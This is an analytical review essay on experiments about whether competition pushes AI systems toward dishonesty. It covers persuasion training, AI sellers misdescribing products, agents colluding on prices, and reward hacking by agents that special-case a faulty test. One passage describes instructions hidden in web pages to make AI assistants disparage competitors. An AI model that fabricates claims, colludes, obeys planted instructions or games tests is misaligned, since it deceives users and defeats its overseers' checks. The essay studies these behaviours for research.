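The pressure premise depends on how much a page loses by staying unaltered when its rivals are rewritten. Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond the Vacuum*. They gave an assistant 1,000 questions with five pages each, and rewrote zero to four of a page's rivals. Their score combines how much of the answer cites a page with how early the citations come. An unaltered page scored 20.03 when its rivals were also unaltered, close to the 20 points it would get if the five pages shared 100 equally. When at least one rival had been rewritten, it averaged about 17.5, a loss of roughly an eighth.

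The table compares leaving a page alone with four ways of rewriting it. The average covers all five levels of competition, from no rewritten rivals to four. Faithfulness is a language model's rating of how closely the content follows the original page.

| | Score, no rivals rewritten | Average score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 20.03 | 17.99 | 8.29 |
| Shortening the page | 23.44 | 21.10 | 7.99 |
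| Adding quotations | 21.96 | 19.60 | 5.08 |
| AgenticGEO, an earlier automated method | 27.95 | 25.20 | 6.71 |
| The researchers' own method | 32.62 | 29.93 | 4.90 |

With this assistant, every technique in the study beat doing nothing on average. Yet once all four rivals had been rewritten, pages that used a single technique scored below 20.03, worse than when no page had been rewritten, which is the pattern of a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers' own method still did well against four rewritten rivals, losing only 11 percent of its score, but none of those rivals used it. If all five pages used it, they would still have to share one answer, and their average score would return to about 20.

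This is good evidence for the pressure premise, at least in a laboratory. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends testing several levels of adoption, as both of these studies did, because tests with a single adopter can't predict what happens once a technique is widespread. But Sourirajan and colleagues chose how many rivals would rewrite their pages, whereas real publishers decide for themselves whether to do so. The losses also varied by assistant. With Llama 3.3, an unaltered page's average score fell only from 20.18 to 19.16.

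If the only shared loss is the effort of rewriting, it is modest, because AI has made that effort small. The loss would be more serious if the pages also became less honest. In the table, the method with the highest score has the lowest faithfulness. But shortening a page raised its score more than adding quotations did and kept it much closer to the original, so pages could gain attention without straying far from the original. With Llama, adding quotations raised the score more than shortening did, so the habits that competition rewards depend partly on the assistant.

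A low faithfulness rating doesn't prove that a rewritten page is dishonest. Sourirajan and colleagues point out that the rating can't distinguish an invented fact from a true one that the original page lacked. They also told the rewriting model not to invent unverifiable quotations, sources or figures.

Some techniques are plainly deceptive. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr added instructions to web pages that told the AI to mark down a competitor. The deception was aimed at the assistant, and a person who reads only its answer would never see the instructions. According to Puerto and colleagues, Nestaas and his coauthors found that this leads to a prisoner's dilemma, though their test used only 50 pages about fictitious products and news.

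## Training language models to win an audience

A company can rewrite a single page to win citations, or it can train the model that writes all its texts so that everything it produces is more likely to win. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in this way to test whether their writing would become less honest as it became more popular. Each training run took an hour or two on a single graphics processor, so cost would deter very few sellers from doing the same.

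### El and Zou's experiment

The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronic products, campaign speeches from the biographies of candidates for Congress, and social media posts from news articles. For each task, El and Zou used 1,024 items for training and a different 1,024 for testing. They instructed the models to be persuasive but to stay faithful to the source.

The audience was another language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 characters. The paper's two sample characters are Dorothy from the film *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read two versions of a text, wrote some thoughts about them and picked one.

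El and Zou tried two ways of training on these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model only on the version that most characters preferred. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict what each character had thought of the two versions. They then had each trained model compete against the original model. The table gives the share of contests that the trained version won, where 50 percent would mean no improvement.

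| | Sales | Elections | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 52.4% | 55.4% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 53.0% | 57.5% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 54.9% | 52.4% |

The paper's abstract calls the highest of these figures a "7.5% engagement boost". Qwen's trained version won 7.51 percentage points more than an even share of its contests. The figure does not measure how much time anyone spent on its posts.

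El and Zou measured dishonesty by having GPT-4o compare each text with its source. For sales misrepresentation, they asked whether the pitch recommended, justified or played down conduct that American consumer law would probably treat as unfair or deceptive. For disinformation, they asked whether the text contained any number that wasn't in the source. They also checked for two problems separate from dishonesty: populist language and encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts. The next table gives the share of texts GPT-4o flagged, with the relative change in brackets.

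| | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: sales misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| Qwen: election disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| Qwen: election populism | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| Qwen: social media disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| Qwen: unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
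| Llama: sales misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Llama: election disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Llama: election populism | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Llama: social media disinformation | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |
| Llama: unsafe encouragement | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |

Many of the relative increases look large because the starting rates were low. Qwen's sales misrepresentation rose by 57 percent, but only from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, which could easily be chance. Qwen's increase on social media, from about 17 dishonest posts to 49, is the only one clearly too large for chance, by a rough calculation that treats every text as independent. Llama's disinformation on social media fell from about 80 posts to 57.

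The abstract also combines figures from different training runs, except for social media, where all the figures come from the same trained model. For sales, it pairs a 6.3% increase from Llama after rejection fine-tuning with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from Llama after text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

Before training, Llama or Qwen could write a sales pitch for a Garmin watch case without mentioning what the case was made of. In El and Zou's example, the pitch after rejection fine-tuning mentioned "high-quality materials", and the one after text feedback described a "soft and flexible silicone material", though the product description didn't mention silicone. In another example, a post gave the death toll of a bombing in Quetta as 80, when the article gave it as at least 78. El and Zou count this kind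 of rounding as disinformation, but not false statements without numbers.

### Whether dishonesty won the contests

The trained models usually won more often and were usually less honest, but the dishonesty didn't necessarily cause the wins. After text feedback, GPT-4o flagged 4.8 percent of Qwen's social media posts for disinformation. Even if every flagged post won, the others must have won at least 55.4 percent of their contests for Qwen to win 57.5 percent overall. Most of the improvement therefore came from posts without invented numbers. Qwen's sales misrepresentation rose most, by 57 percent, after the training that gained it almost no customers. Llama became more popular on social media while inventing fewer numbers.

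Dishonesty may have contributed more than this, because the checks can miss exaggeration that involves no numbers. El and Zou also report strong correlations between popularity and misconduct in eight of ten combinations of model and check. But each correlation is based on only three models, one untrained and two trained, which is too few for it to mean much. A direct test of the reward premise would compare two pitches for the same watch case that differed only in what they said about silicone.

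El and Zou tested Llama's sales pitches on people. They showed two groups 49 pairs of pitches, one written before training and one after training with text feedback, and kept the answers of 38 people who passed attention checks. These people chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, close to the 55.9 percent among simulated customers. The significance test overstates the certainty because it treats the 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24. Still, the result is reasonable evidence that the simulated customers' preferences resembled those of real people.

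It is much weaker evidence that people reward deception. GPT-4o's checks suggest that 2.6 percent of the trained model's pitches misrepresented the product. At that rate, only one or two of the 49 pitches would have done so, and the participants were mostly choosing between two honest pitches.

### A simulated audience and automated checks

The simulated customers saw the two pitches but not the product description, so they couldn't know that the silicone was invented. They also never received the case, so they couldn't return it or leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrications, but reply that simulated customers would be realistic if people leave their shopping to AI assistants, as they may soon do. That is a fair point if the assistant relies only on the pitch, but it could also look up the product.

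El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a city or the country. The trained models won by similar or larger margins. On average, sales misrepresentation rose by 18 percent and populism by 19 percent, election disinformation didn't change, and unsafe encouragement fell by 6 percent. Social media disinformation rose by 77 percent in one of the four trained models and fell in the other three, for an average rise of 9 percent.

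They suggest that populism and exaggerated marketing appeal to almost everyone, while disinformation and unsafe encouragement appeal to people with particular outlooks, which the film characters had but the demographic profiles lacked. They conclude that the effect is real but depends on the audience and the measure used. With so few flagged texts, chance could also explain much of the difference.

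The checks are uncertain. El and Zou compared GPT-4o's answers with human judgments on 20 texts for each check. They agreed on 18 texts for four of the checks and on 16 for unsafe encouragement. A check that gets 18 out of 20 right could have a true accuracy from about 70 to 99 percent, and most of the changes in the table are smaller than two percentage points. El and Zou also report standard deviations, but these come from running the same check three times, so they measure how consistent GPT-4o's answers were and not how much the results would vary with different products or another round of training.

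The study bears on the reward premise but doesn't test the pressure or shared-loss premises. El and Zou compared each trained model with its own earlier version, or with the same model trained by the other method. No honest seller in the experiment lost money, went out of business or decided to copy a rival. If two sellers trained equally well, each would again win half of the contests because of how the contests are scored. Whether they would be worse off than before depends on effects that the experiment leaves out, such as lost customer trust.

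### What persuades people in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion and accuracy together in three much larger experiments, with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100. Most then talked, typically for about nine minutes, with one of 19 language models that argued for a particular side, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the statement again. A version of GPT-4o with web search checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made. In a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

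Hackenburg and colleagues tried several ways of making the models more persuasive. In one, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that GPT-4o predicted would be most persuasive. In another, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. For four comparisons, the table shows the difference in persuasion, in points on the 100-point scale, and in the share of accurate claims, in percentage points.

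| | Persuasion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the reply predicted to persuade most (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| Telling the largest Llama model to use fabricated information | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

The most persuasive models were usually the ones that made the most factual claims. Of eight strategies, arguing with facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 when models were simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But when the new version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, and only 62 percent were accurate. With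 other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78 percent were accurate.

False claims therefore seem to have been a by-product of making many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. After accounting for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate claims were more persuasive. The instruction to fabricate didn't increase persuasion either, but this was a mild test because it added only two or three inaccurate claims per hundred. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports a similar result for AI agents that bid against one another for work. Explicit permission to deceive made them lie more often, but one group of high-performing models won 66 percent of the time with permission and 80 percent when the instructions didn't mention deception.

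This is evidence against the reward premise in its simplest form. People responded to the number of factual claims, so an honest speaker who offered just as many true ones could have done as well. But true claims are harder to find than plausible ones, and a company that trains only for persuasion has no reason to prefer them. In the 500 conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues predicted would be most persuasive, the models made 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7 percent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 percent overall. That is more than six inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. Competition can therefore make speakers less accurate even when listeners don't prefer falsehoods.

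Imitating persuasive conversations is the closest of these methods to rejection fine-tuning, but it made the models more accurate and no more persuasive. Many of the conversations came from GPT-4o and may have been better examples than the Llama models' usual output, so training on successful conversations doesn't have to reduce honesty if the conversations themselves are honest.

### When the truth is on the other side

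The advantage of lying also depends on what the speaker is trying to prove. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model then argued for or against it. Fact-checking classified 91 percent of the theories as false.

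When GPT-4o had permission to lie, it raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100 when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against. The difference in size wasn't statistically significant. In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against the theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but arguing for it raised belief by only 4.6. Requiring honesty thus weakened the effect of arguing for the false theory by more than 60 percent, while weakening the effect of arguing against it little, if at all.

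Part of that loss came from conversations in which GPT-4o refused to promote the theory or ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory under the rule, it kept 64 percent of its earlier effect. Even the most accurate quarter of these conversations raised belief by about 5 points, because a model can mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Accuracy scores like those of Hackenburg and colleagues don't capture this kind of dishonesty.

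This suggests that competition pushes sellers of bad products toward dishonesty more than sellers of good ones. The maker of a good watch case loses little by describing it accurately, while the maker of a bad one needs invented claims to compete. Participants also showed no sign of punishing the model that promoted conspiracy theories. They rated it as more informative and its arguments as stronger, perhaps because they already half believed what it said.

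Costello and colleagues also tested four newer models, all with permission to invent evidence.

| | Change in belief when told to promote the theory | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

Of the three models that usually followed the instruction, the one that made the fewest false claims persuaded people most. More lying therefore didn't guarantee more persuasion, but the models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that lying made them less persuasive. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, so a capable model won't necessarily lie when told to.

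People were also more cautious in public than in private. Participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After the models argued against a theory, the proportion of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion willing to post against it rose by 22. When the models argued for a theory, the proportion willing to promote it rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model. Costello and colleagues suggest that people worry about their reputation when they share something doubtful. El and Zou's simulated users had no reputation to protect when they liked a post.

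### Stronger training and possible fixes

El and Zou trained their models with a single pass through the winning texts. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, applied more pressure through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and is trained towards those that earn the highest reward. Their models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, played prosecutors in cases tried at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, and another language model played a juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three rounds to argue, and its reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's estimated probability of conviction.

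With a stubborn juror who started at 10 percent, the smaller model's average increase in that probability went from 49 to 86 percentage points, and the larger model's from 37 to 86. Fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six. In the case of Francis Smith, indicted for killing Thomas Millwood in 1804 during a ghost scare in Hammersmith, a model claimed with no basis in the evidence that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night. The models also fabricated more when Wei and colleagues had them sell houses or give nutrition advice, tasks they hadn't been trained on.

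The models were more dishonest when the juror was harder to persuade. After training against a juror who began undecided, they used false information in 73 percent of trials, but against the stubborn juror they used it in nearly all.

Wei and colleagues also examined which of 42 tactics were associated with larger changes in belief, after allowing for the strength of each case and differences between models and instructions. Misrepresentation, false information and pressing the juror to change their mind were among the most successful, though logical argument also worked. This supports the reward premise more directly than El and Zou's results do. But the juror was a language model, and the same model served as the auditor that identified the tactics. Hackenburg and colleagues found no such advantage for false claims when the audience was human.

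The experiment then compared four remedies:

- **Instructions.** A list of acceptable and unacceptable tactics reduced the number of unacceptable ones per trial by 6 percent for the smaller model and 14 percent for the larger.
- **Honest examples.** Training first on clean arguments by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, reduced it by 45 and 16 percent.
- **Penalties.** Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each unacceptable tactic reduced it by 57 and 55 percent, or by 72 and 61 percent in combination with the examples from GPT-5.4-mini.
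- **Detecting fabrications.** Training the models to recognize their own fabrications made them almost perfect at it but hardly changed how they argued.

The benefits of instructions and examples faded once the models were trained only to persuade. Some models correctly listed the forbidden tactics in their written reasoning just before using them. Penalties worked better because they changed what the training rewarded. But they reduced distortion less than coercion, so they were weakest on honesty. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) also found that training aimed at honesty made a model lie less often. It found no clear change in either direction after 50 steps of reinforcement learning, so a small amount of competitive training may do little harm.

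Penalties also limited how persuasive the models became. Training for persuasion alone increased the change in the juror's belief by about 75 percent for the smaller model and 130 percent for the larger. With penalties and no examples, the increases were 27 and 26 percent, and adding GPT-5.4-mini's examples raised them to 31 and 49 percent. A company that trained with penalties would therefore have a less persuasive model than a competitor that didn't, which is the situation the pressure premise describes.

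None of these experiments lets rival companies decide whether to accept that sacrifice. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) comes closer by training both sides of a bargain. Qwen3-8B models trained only to maximize their own payoff became more deceptive, though the reward had no term for deception. When buyer and seller trained together, they settled into a one-sided equilibrium that reduced their combined gains from trade.

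## AI sellers that can misstate what they sell

El and Zou's simulated customers chose between sales pitches but never received the product. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, AI sellers traded repeatedly with buyers who found out what they had bought.

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), Lei, Nguyen and colleagues built a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin, where ten sellers and ten buyers trade for ten rounds. All of them run on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In each round, a seller decides how many good and poor products to make and how to advertise them. Buyers learn the true quality only after paying. Prices are fixed, so sellers can't undercut one another.

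| | Cost to make | Price | Worth to the buyer | Seller earns | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good product, described honestly | $4 | $8 | $12 | $4 | $4 |
| Poor product, described honestly | $2 | $3 | $4 | $1 | $1 |
| Poor product, sold as good | $2 | $8 | $4 | $6 | −$4 |

The incentive to lie is even larger than the table shows, because poor products are cheaper to make. Each seller can spend $18 a round on production, enough for nine poor products or four good ones. Selling nine poor products as good would earn $54, while selling four good ones honestly would earn $16.

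### Ratings and warrants

In one version of the market, only reputation restrains sellers. Buyers give each purchase a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the totals appear beside the seller's name after a delay. A seller with a bad record can wipe it and start again.

In the other version, sellers can also offer a warrant by staking $8 on the claim that a product is good. A buyer who receives a poor product can pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake. The seller then loses $2 on the sale (8 − 2 − 8), and the buyer gains $3 (4 − 8 + 8 − 1). Sellers who told the truth get their stake back.

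If *p* is the chance that a buyer successfully challenges a warranted lie, the lie earns 6 − 8*p* on average. An honest sale of a good product earns 4. Honesty therefore pays better when

6 − 8*p* < 4, which simplifies to *p* > 1/4.

A challenge costs a buyer $1 and wins $8 if the claim was false, so it is worth making whenever the chance of a lie is above 1/8.

The threshold of 1/4 is based on comparing one lie with one honest sale, but a seller with a limited budget can make more than twice as many lies as honest sales. In a round, nine warranted lies earn 54 − 72*p* dollars, compared with $16 for four honest sales. If every product sells and stakes don't come out of the production budget, honesty earns more only when *p* is above 0.53.

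Warrants are also voluntary, so a seller can lie without one and keep the whole $6. The system works only if buyers reject claims made without a warrant. Lei and colleagues show that when warrants are unavailable, buyers who expect lies should refuse anything advertised as good, so only poor products sell, as in Akerlof's market for lemons. A seller then earns $9 a round from nine poor products, but could earn $16 from four good ones if warrants were available. Every seller would gain from having warrants available, so this market satisfies the shared-loss premise when buyers are careful.

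### What the sellers did

The table gives averages over five runs of each version.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Good products sold honestly | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Poor products sold honestly | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Poor products sold as good | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Warrants cut lies from 13 percent of sales to 3 percent, and buyers and sellers both did better. But the reasons differ from those in the theory, because the buyers weren't careful and bought everything on offer. A bad rating or a missing warrant therefore never lost a seller a sale.

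A seller who cared only about profit would have lied all the time. The GPT-4o sellers were far more honest than that. With ratings but no warrants, they averaged about $12 a round, while a completely honest seller could have earned $16. Warrants raised the average to about $16, largely because sellers spent 92 percent of their production budget, up from 64 percent without warrants.

The reported totals are exactly what they would be if no seller had forfeited a stake, so the warrants didn't work by punishing liars either. The 14 remaining lies earned the full $6 each, probably because the sellers left them unwarranted or the buyers didn't challenge them. With warrants, the sellers' written reasoning dealt more with quality and truthful marketing and less with repairing a damaged reputation. GPT-4o seems to have responded to the description of a penalty in the rules, without anyone having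 to impose it. A seller trained hard on profit might notice that it could ignore those rules.

The experiment also provides little evidence about competition, because every product sold and so one seller's lie took no customers from the others. Lei and colleagues prove that under these conditions the sellers do not face a prisoner's dilemma. Their results concern the temptation to lie when quality is hidden, which would be just as strong for a lone seller.

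In the ratings-only version, the researchers also asked every seller in every round how it would handle five opportunities to cheat. All of them said they would switch to poor products in a final round. On average, 63 percent said they would wipe a bad record, 43 percent would sell poor products before buyers had any history to judge by, 23 percent would cut prices to build a rating quickly, and 16 percent would exploit the delay in ratings.

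The unanimous answer is weaker evidence than it looks, because the question asked sellers to imagine that the market was about to close and their reputation would disappear, and it suggested maximizing profit as the reason to switch. Still, in the market itself, the sellers' reasoning turned to deception more often in rounds 8 to 10, when a good reputation had little time left to raise profits. Purely profit-seeking sellers would have lied from the first round, so they would have shown no such rise. Human sellers behave similarly. Lei and colleagues cite a finding that negative feedback about eBay sellers rises by 44 percent before they leave the site.

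### A price war in which nobody could cut prices

Lei and colleagues then posted alarming news in the sellers' message channel at the start of some runs. The three notices were about higher platform fees, competitors' price cuts of 18 to 25 percent, and a loan payment due within seven days. The table gives the average number of poor products sold as good.

| Notice | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
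|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Higher fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Warrants nearly eliminated lying under two of the notices but made little difference under the price-war notice. Lei and colleagues suggest that warrants are weakest when competition squeezes profit margins. But prices in this market were fixed, so no margin shrank and the price war existed only in the notice. The number of lies also varied so much between runs that the price-war notice may have had the same effect as the other two. With warrants, runs under that notice averaged 8.0 lies, with a standard deviation of 7.8.

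More strangely, without warrants, sellers lied much less under pressure than without it. The sellers in the pressure runs could exchange messages, and their instructions invited them to share plans and experience. If the sellers in the other runs couldn't exchange messages, talking to one another may have reduced lying at least as much as warrants did, but the paper contradicts itself on whether they could. Runs with messages and no bad news would help settle the question.

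Results varied widely even under the same rules. With ratings only, sellers misdescribed an average of 131.6 products in the runs with the interviews, nearly three times the 45.8 in the comparison above. The fall from 45.8 to 14.0 is too large to dismiss as chance, but its exact size means little.

### Warrants with human participants

*Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) tested warrants, which let sellers stake money on their claims, with 250 people over about 5,000 rounds of sales. AI sellers deceived human buyers when only ratings restrained them, and the option of using warrants reduced the deception.

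*Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025) gives more figures from what appears to be the same experiment. Warrants raised sales nearly twice as much as reputation did, without hurting honest sellers. They also brought a product's first sale forward by nearly half the length of the experiment. This matters most to newcomers, because a publisher without the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*'s reputation could offer a warrant on its first day.

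There is some evidence that warrants also improve news. In *Truth warrants*, Nichols (2025) let social media users stake money on the truth of what they shared. Across three large studies, this improved the quality of the news people shared and made readers judge it to be more accurate. People also became less inclined to share false news when sharing it paid and they had no money at stake.

In TruthMarketTwin, a program has access to the true quality of every product and settles each challenge correctly. A challenge to a headline needs a judge, who can be slow, expensive or wrong. Warrants also cover only what someone claims, so they don't deter sellers from misleading buyers by choosing which facts to mention.

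### Penalizing sellers on the strength of complaints

Most platforms can't check every claim a seller makes, but they do receive complaints. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a reputation penalty based only on complaints. They simulated a market using real catalogues covering 3,350 brands. An AI merchant sees some of a product's true features and its rivals' listings, then writes its own listing. They measured fabrication as the share of the merchant's added features that don't appear in the product's full record.

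Under pressure to win sales or match rivals, four models fabricated 63 to 80 percent of what they added, despite instructions to be honest. Six wordings of that instruction made little difference to the two models that fabricated most. The only wording that helped much was a warning about the reputation penalty, and only with GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which still fabricated 48 and 43 percent under pressure to win.

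Competition itself seems to matter in Yang and colleagues' study, unlike in TruthMarketTwin. Merchants fabricated very little when their products were distinctive, and much more when many merchants sold the same thing. A merchant whose product is the same as everyone else's can make it stand out only by inventing features.

The additions also attracted AI customers. Four models each chose between an honest listing and the same listing with invented features. Llama 3.3 picked the padded version almost every time, and GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so at least 95 percent of the time. Gemma 3 picked it least often, but still 80 percent of the time when it had one invented feature and more often when it had several. This comes close to testing the reward premise directly, which El and Zou didn't do. But the padded listing also had more features, so true additions might have worked just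 as well, as they apparently did with Hackenburg and colleagues' human participants.

The platform lowers a merchant's reputation after each round by

*c* · (1 + λ*r*) · (*D* − τ), or zero if *D* is below τ.

Here *D* is the rate of complaints, *r* is the merchant's current reputation from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the penalty's overall severity. The allowance τ protects honest merchants, who also receive some mistaken complaints. The term λ makes the penalty harsher for trusted merchants, because buyers scrutinize them less and so complain less about the same lie.

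The researchers set τ at about 0.075 and λ at about 3.6. With these values, a merchant loses nothing if 5 percent of buyers complain. If 17.5 percent complain, a merchant with no reputation loses 0.1*c*, and one with a perfect reputation loses 0.46*c*. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, but only 89 to 96 percent under five alternative penalties.

The penalty alone hardly changed what the merchants wrote. They lost sales but kept fabricating, apparently without connecting the two. Their behaviour changed when they received a short note just after their reputation fell. The note told them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have reduced them, but it didn't mention honesty. When the note stayed in a merchant's memory, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other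 two. A generic note delivered at the same times had no effect.

Game theory usually assumes that players notice the consequences of their choices, but these merchants needed the note to do so. The platform can't add the note alone, because it goes into the merchant's own software, but a merchant who wants more sales has a reason to install it. The penalty also protects buyers from merchants who never learn, because a low reputation reduces those merchants' sales. Selection therefore favours honesty here, unlike in the earlier model, where it favoured exaggeration.

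This protection depends on misled buyers complaining more often than satisfied ones, and it collapsed when the researchers made the two rates nearly equal. That is a serious limitation when the product is information, because someone who believes a false article has no reason to complain about it.

### A year of running vending machines

The merchants in these experiments made one kind of decision for a few rounds. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that ran whole businesses for a simulated year. Each of the 20 runs typically had four agents, which operated vending machines at the same location and competed for customers. They ordered stock, set prices and emailed one another. Their instructions neither encouraged nor discouraged deception.

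The 13 models sent 2,583 emails. An AI judge and a program that checked claims against the simulation's records classified 12.6 percent of them as misaligned, meaning they contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. Two judges from other companies put the figure at 11.5 and 10.4 percent. Every run had at least one misaligned email, and about 65 percent of the misaligned emails made false factual claims.

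These emails went to rivals, not customers, so the false claims couldn't win an audience. Many of the claims may have been mistakes. Most were about past payments or deliveries, and the agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against their bank records. In 73 percent of those cases, the agent had looked at the records within the previous day and still got the facts wrong. The main judge found no deliberate deception in the agents' reasoning behind 131 emails with false claims, though it saw only summaries of that reasoning. It found knowing misrepresentation behind 69 other emails that had looked harmless.

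Li and colleagues looked for conditions that made a misaligned email more likely:

- **A bad email from the same rival.** Receiving one recently raised the odds of sending one by 65 percent, the strongest link they found.
- **Low stock.** This raised the odds by 58 percent, but the link was weaker with the other two judges' classifications.
- **Falling revenue.** This had no clear effect, but the test covered only 196 emails.
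- **Time.** The odds fell by about 10 percent every 30 days, which leaves them at about a quarter of their starting level by the end of the year.

Misconduct declined over time, which counts against the idea that prolonged competition steadily erodes honesty. It also didn't surge near the end, as would be expected if the agents had acted on GPT-4o's answers about the final round in TruthMarketTwin. Li and colleagues can't tell whether misconduct fell because agents stopped testing one another, because they had less to gain from one another later on, or because those that behaved badly went bankrupt. Bankruptcy can't be the whole explanation, because individual agents also behaved better over time.

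Competition cost the agents money. Twelve models earned an average of $1,447 in the shared market and $3,076 when they ran the same business alone. But sharing customers would reduce profits even if everyone were honest, so the difference isn't evidence for the shared-loss premise.

### Cooperation at the customers' expense

About a fifth of the misaligned emails involved collusion. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that Gemini 3 Pro join a group of operators charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

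Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports the same tendency in a simpler pricing game with three to eight agents. The agents had agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and when they didn't, they watched a public list and matched each other's prices to the penny. AI sellers can therefore escape a race to the bottom when doing so raises their profits. In these cases the sellers were competing on price, and customers would have been better off if they had kept competing.

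Anthropic's agents could talk to one another in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but their cooperation ended when they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment. Copies of one model tend to reason alike, so sellers that run on the same model could all become dishonest at once.

### Cheating that spreads without competition

AI agents can also pick up dishonest habits from agents they work with. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. Agents could honestly submit the correct code anyway or report the faulty test, or they could break the instructions by writing code that detected the test and returned the answer it expected.

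Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Among agents that worked in teams and could read their teammates' submissions, 4 percent cheated when they saw only honest work, and 94 percent cheated when they saw a cheat that the system had accepted.

These figures come from GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used most. The other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing a cheat accepted, though some did so less readily. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate get away with cheating.

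Under competitive pressure, a rival's lie takes customers away from honest sellers, so they lose more by staying honest. A teammate's cheat had no such effect, because honest code failed the faulty test whether or not anyone else cheated. Vaid suggests that the accepted cheat worked partly as permission and partly as a demonstration. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". But permission doesn't fully explain the cheating, because when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat and left it visible in the record, 34 percent of the agents who saw it still cheated.

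Remedies that change the payoffs, such as fines and warrants, may therefore miss part of the problem. Warnings helped more when they came early. When an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule before the system had labelled the cheat, 20 percent of agents cheated, compared with 82 percent when the warning came after the system had accepted it.

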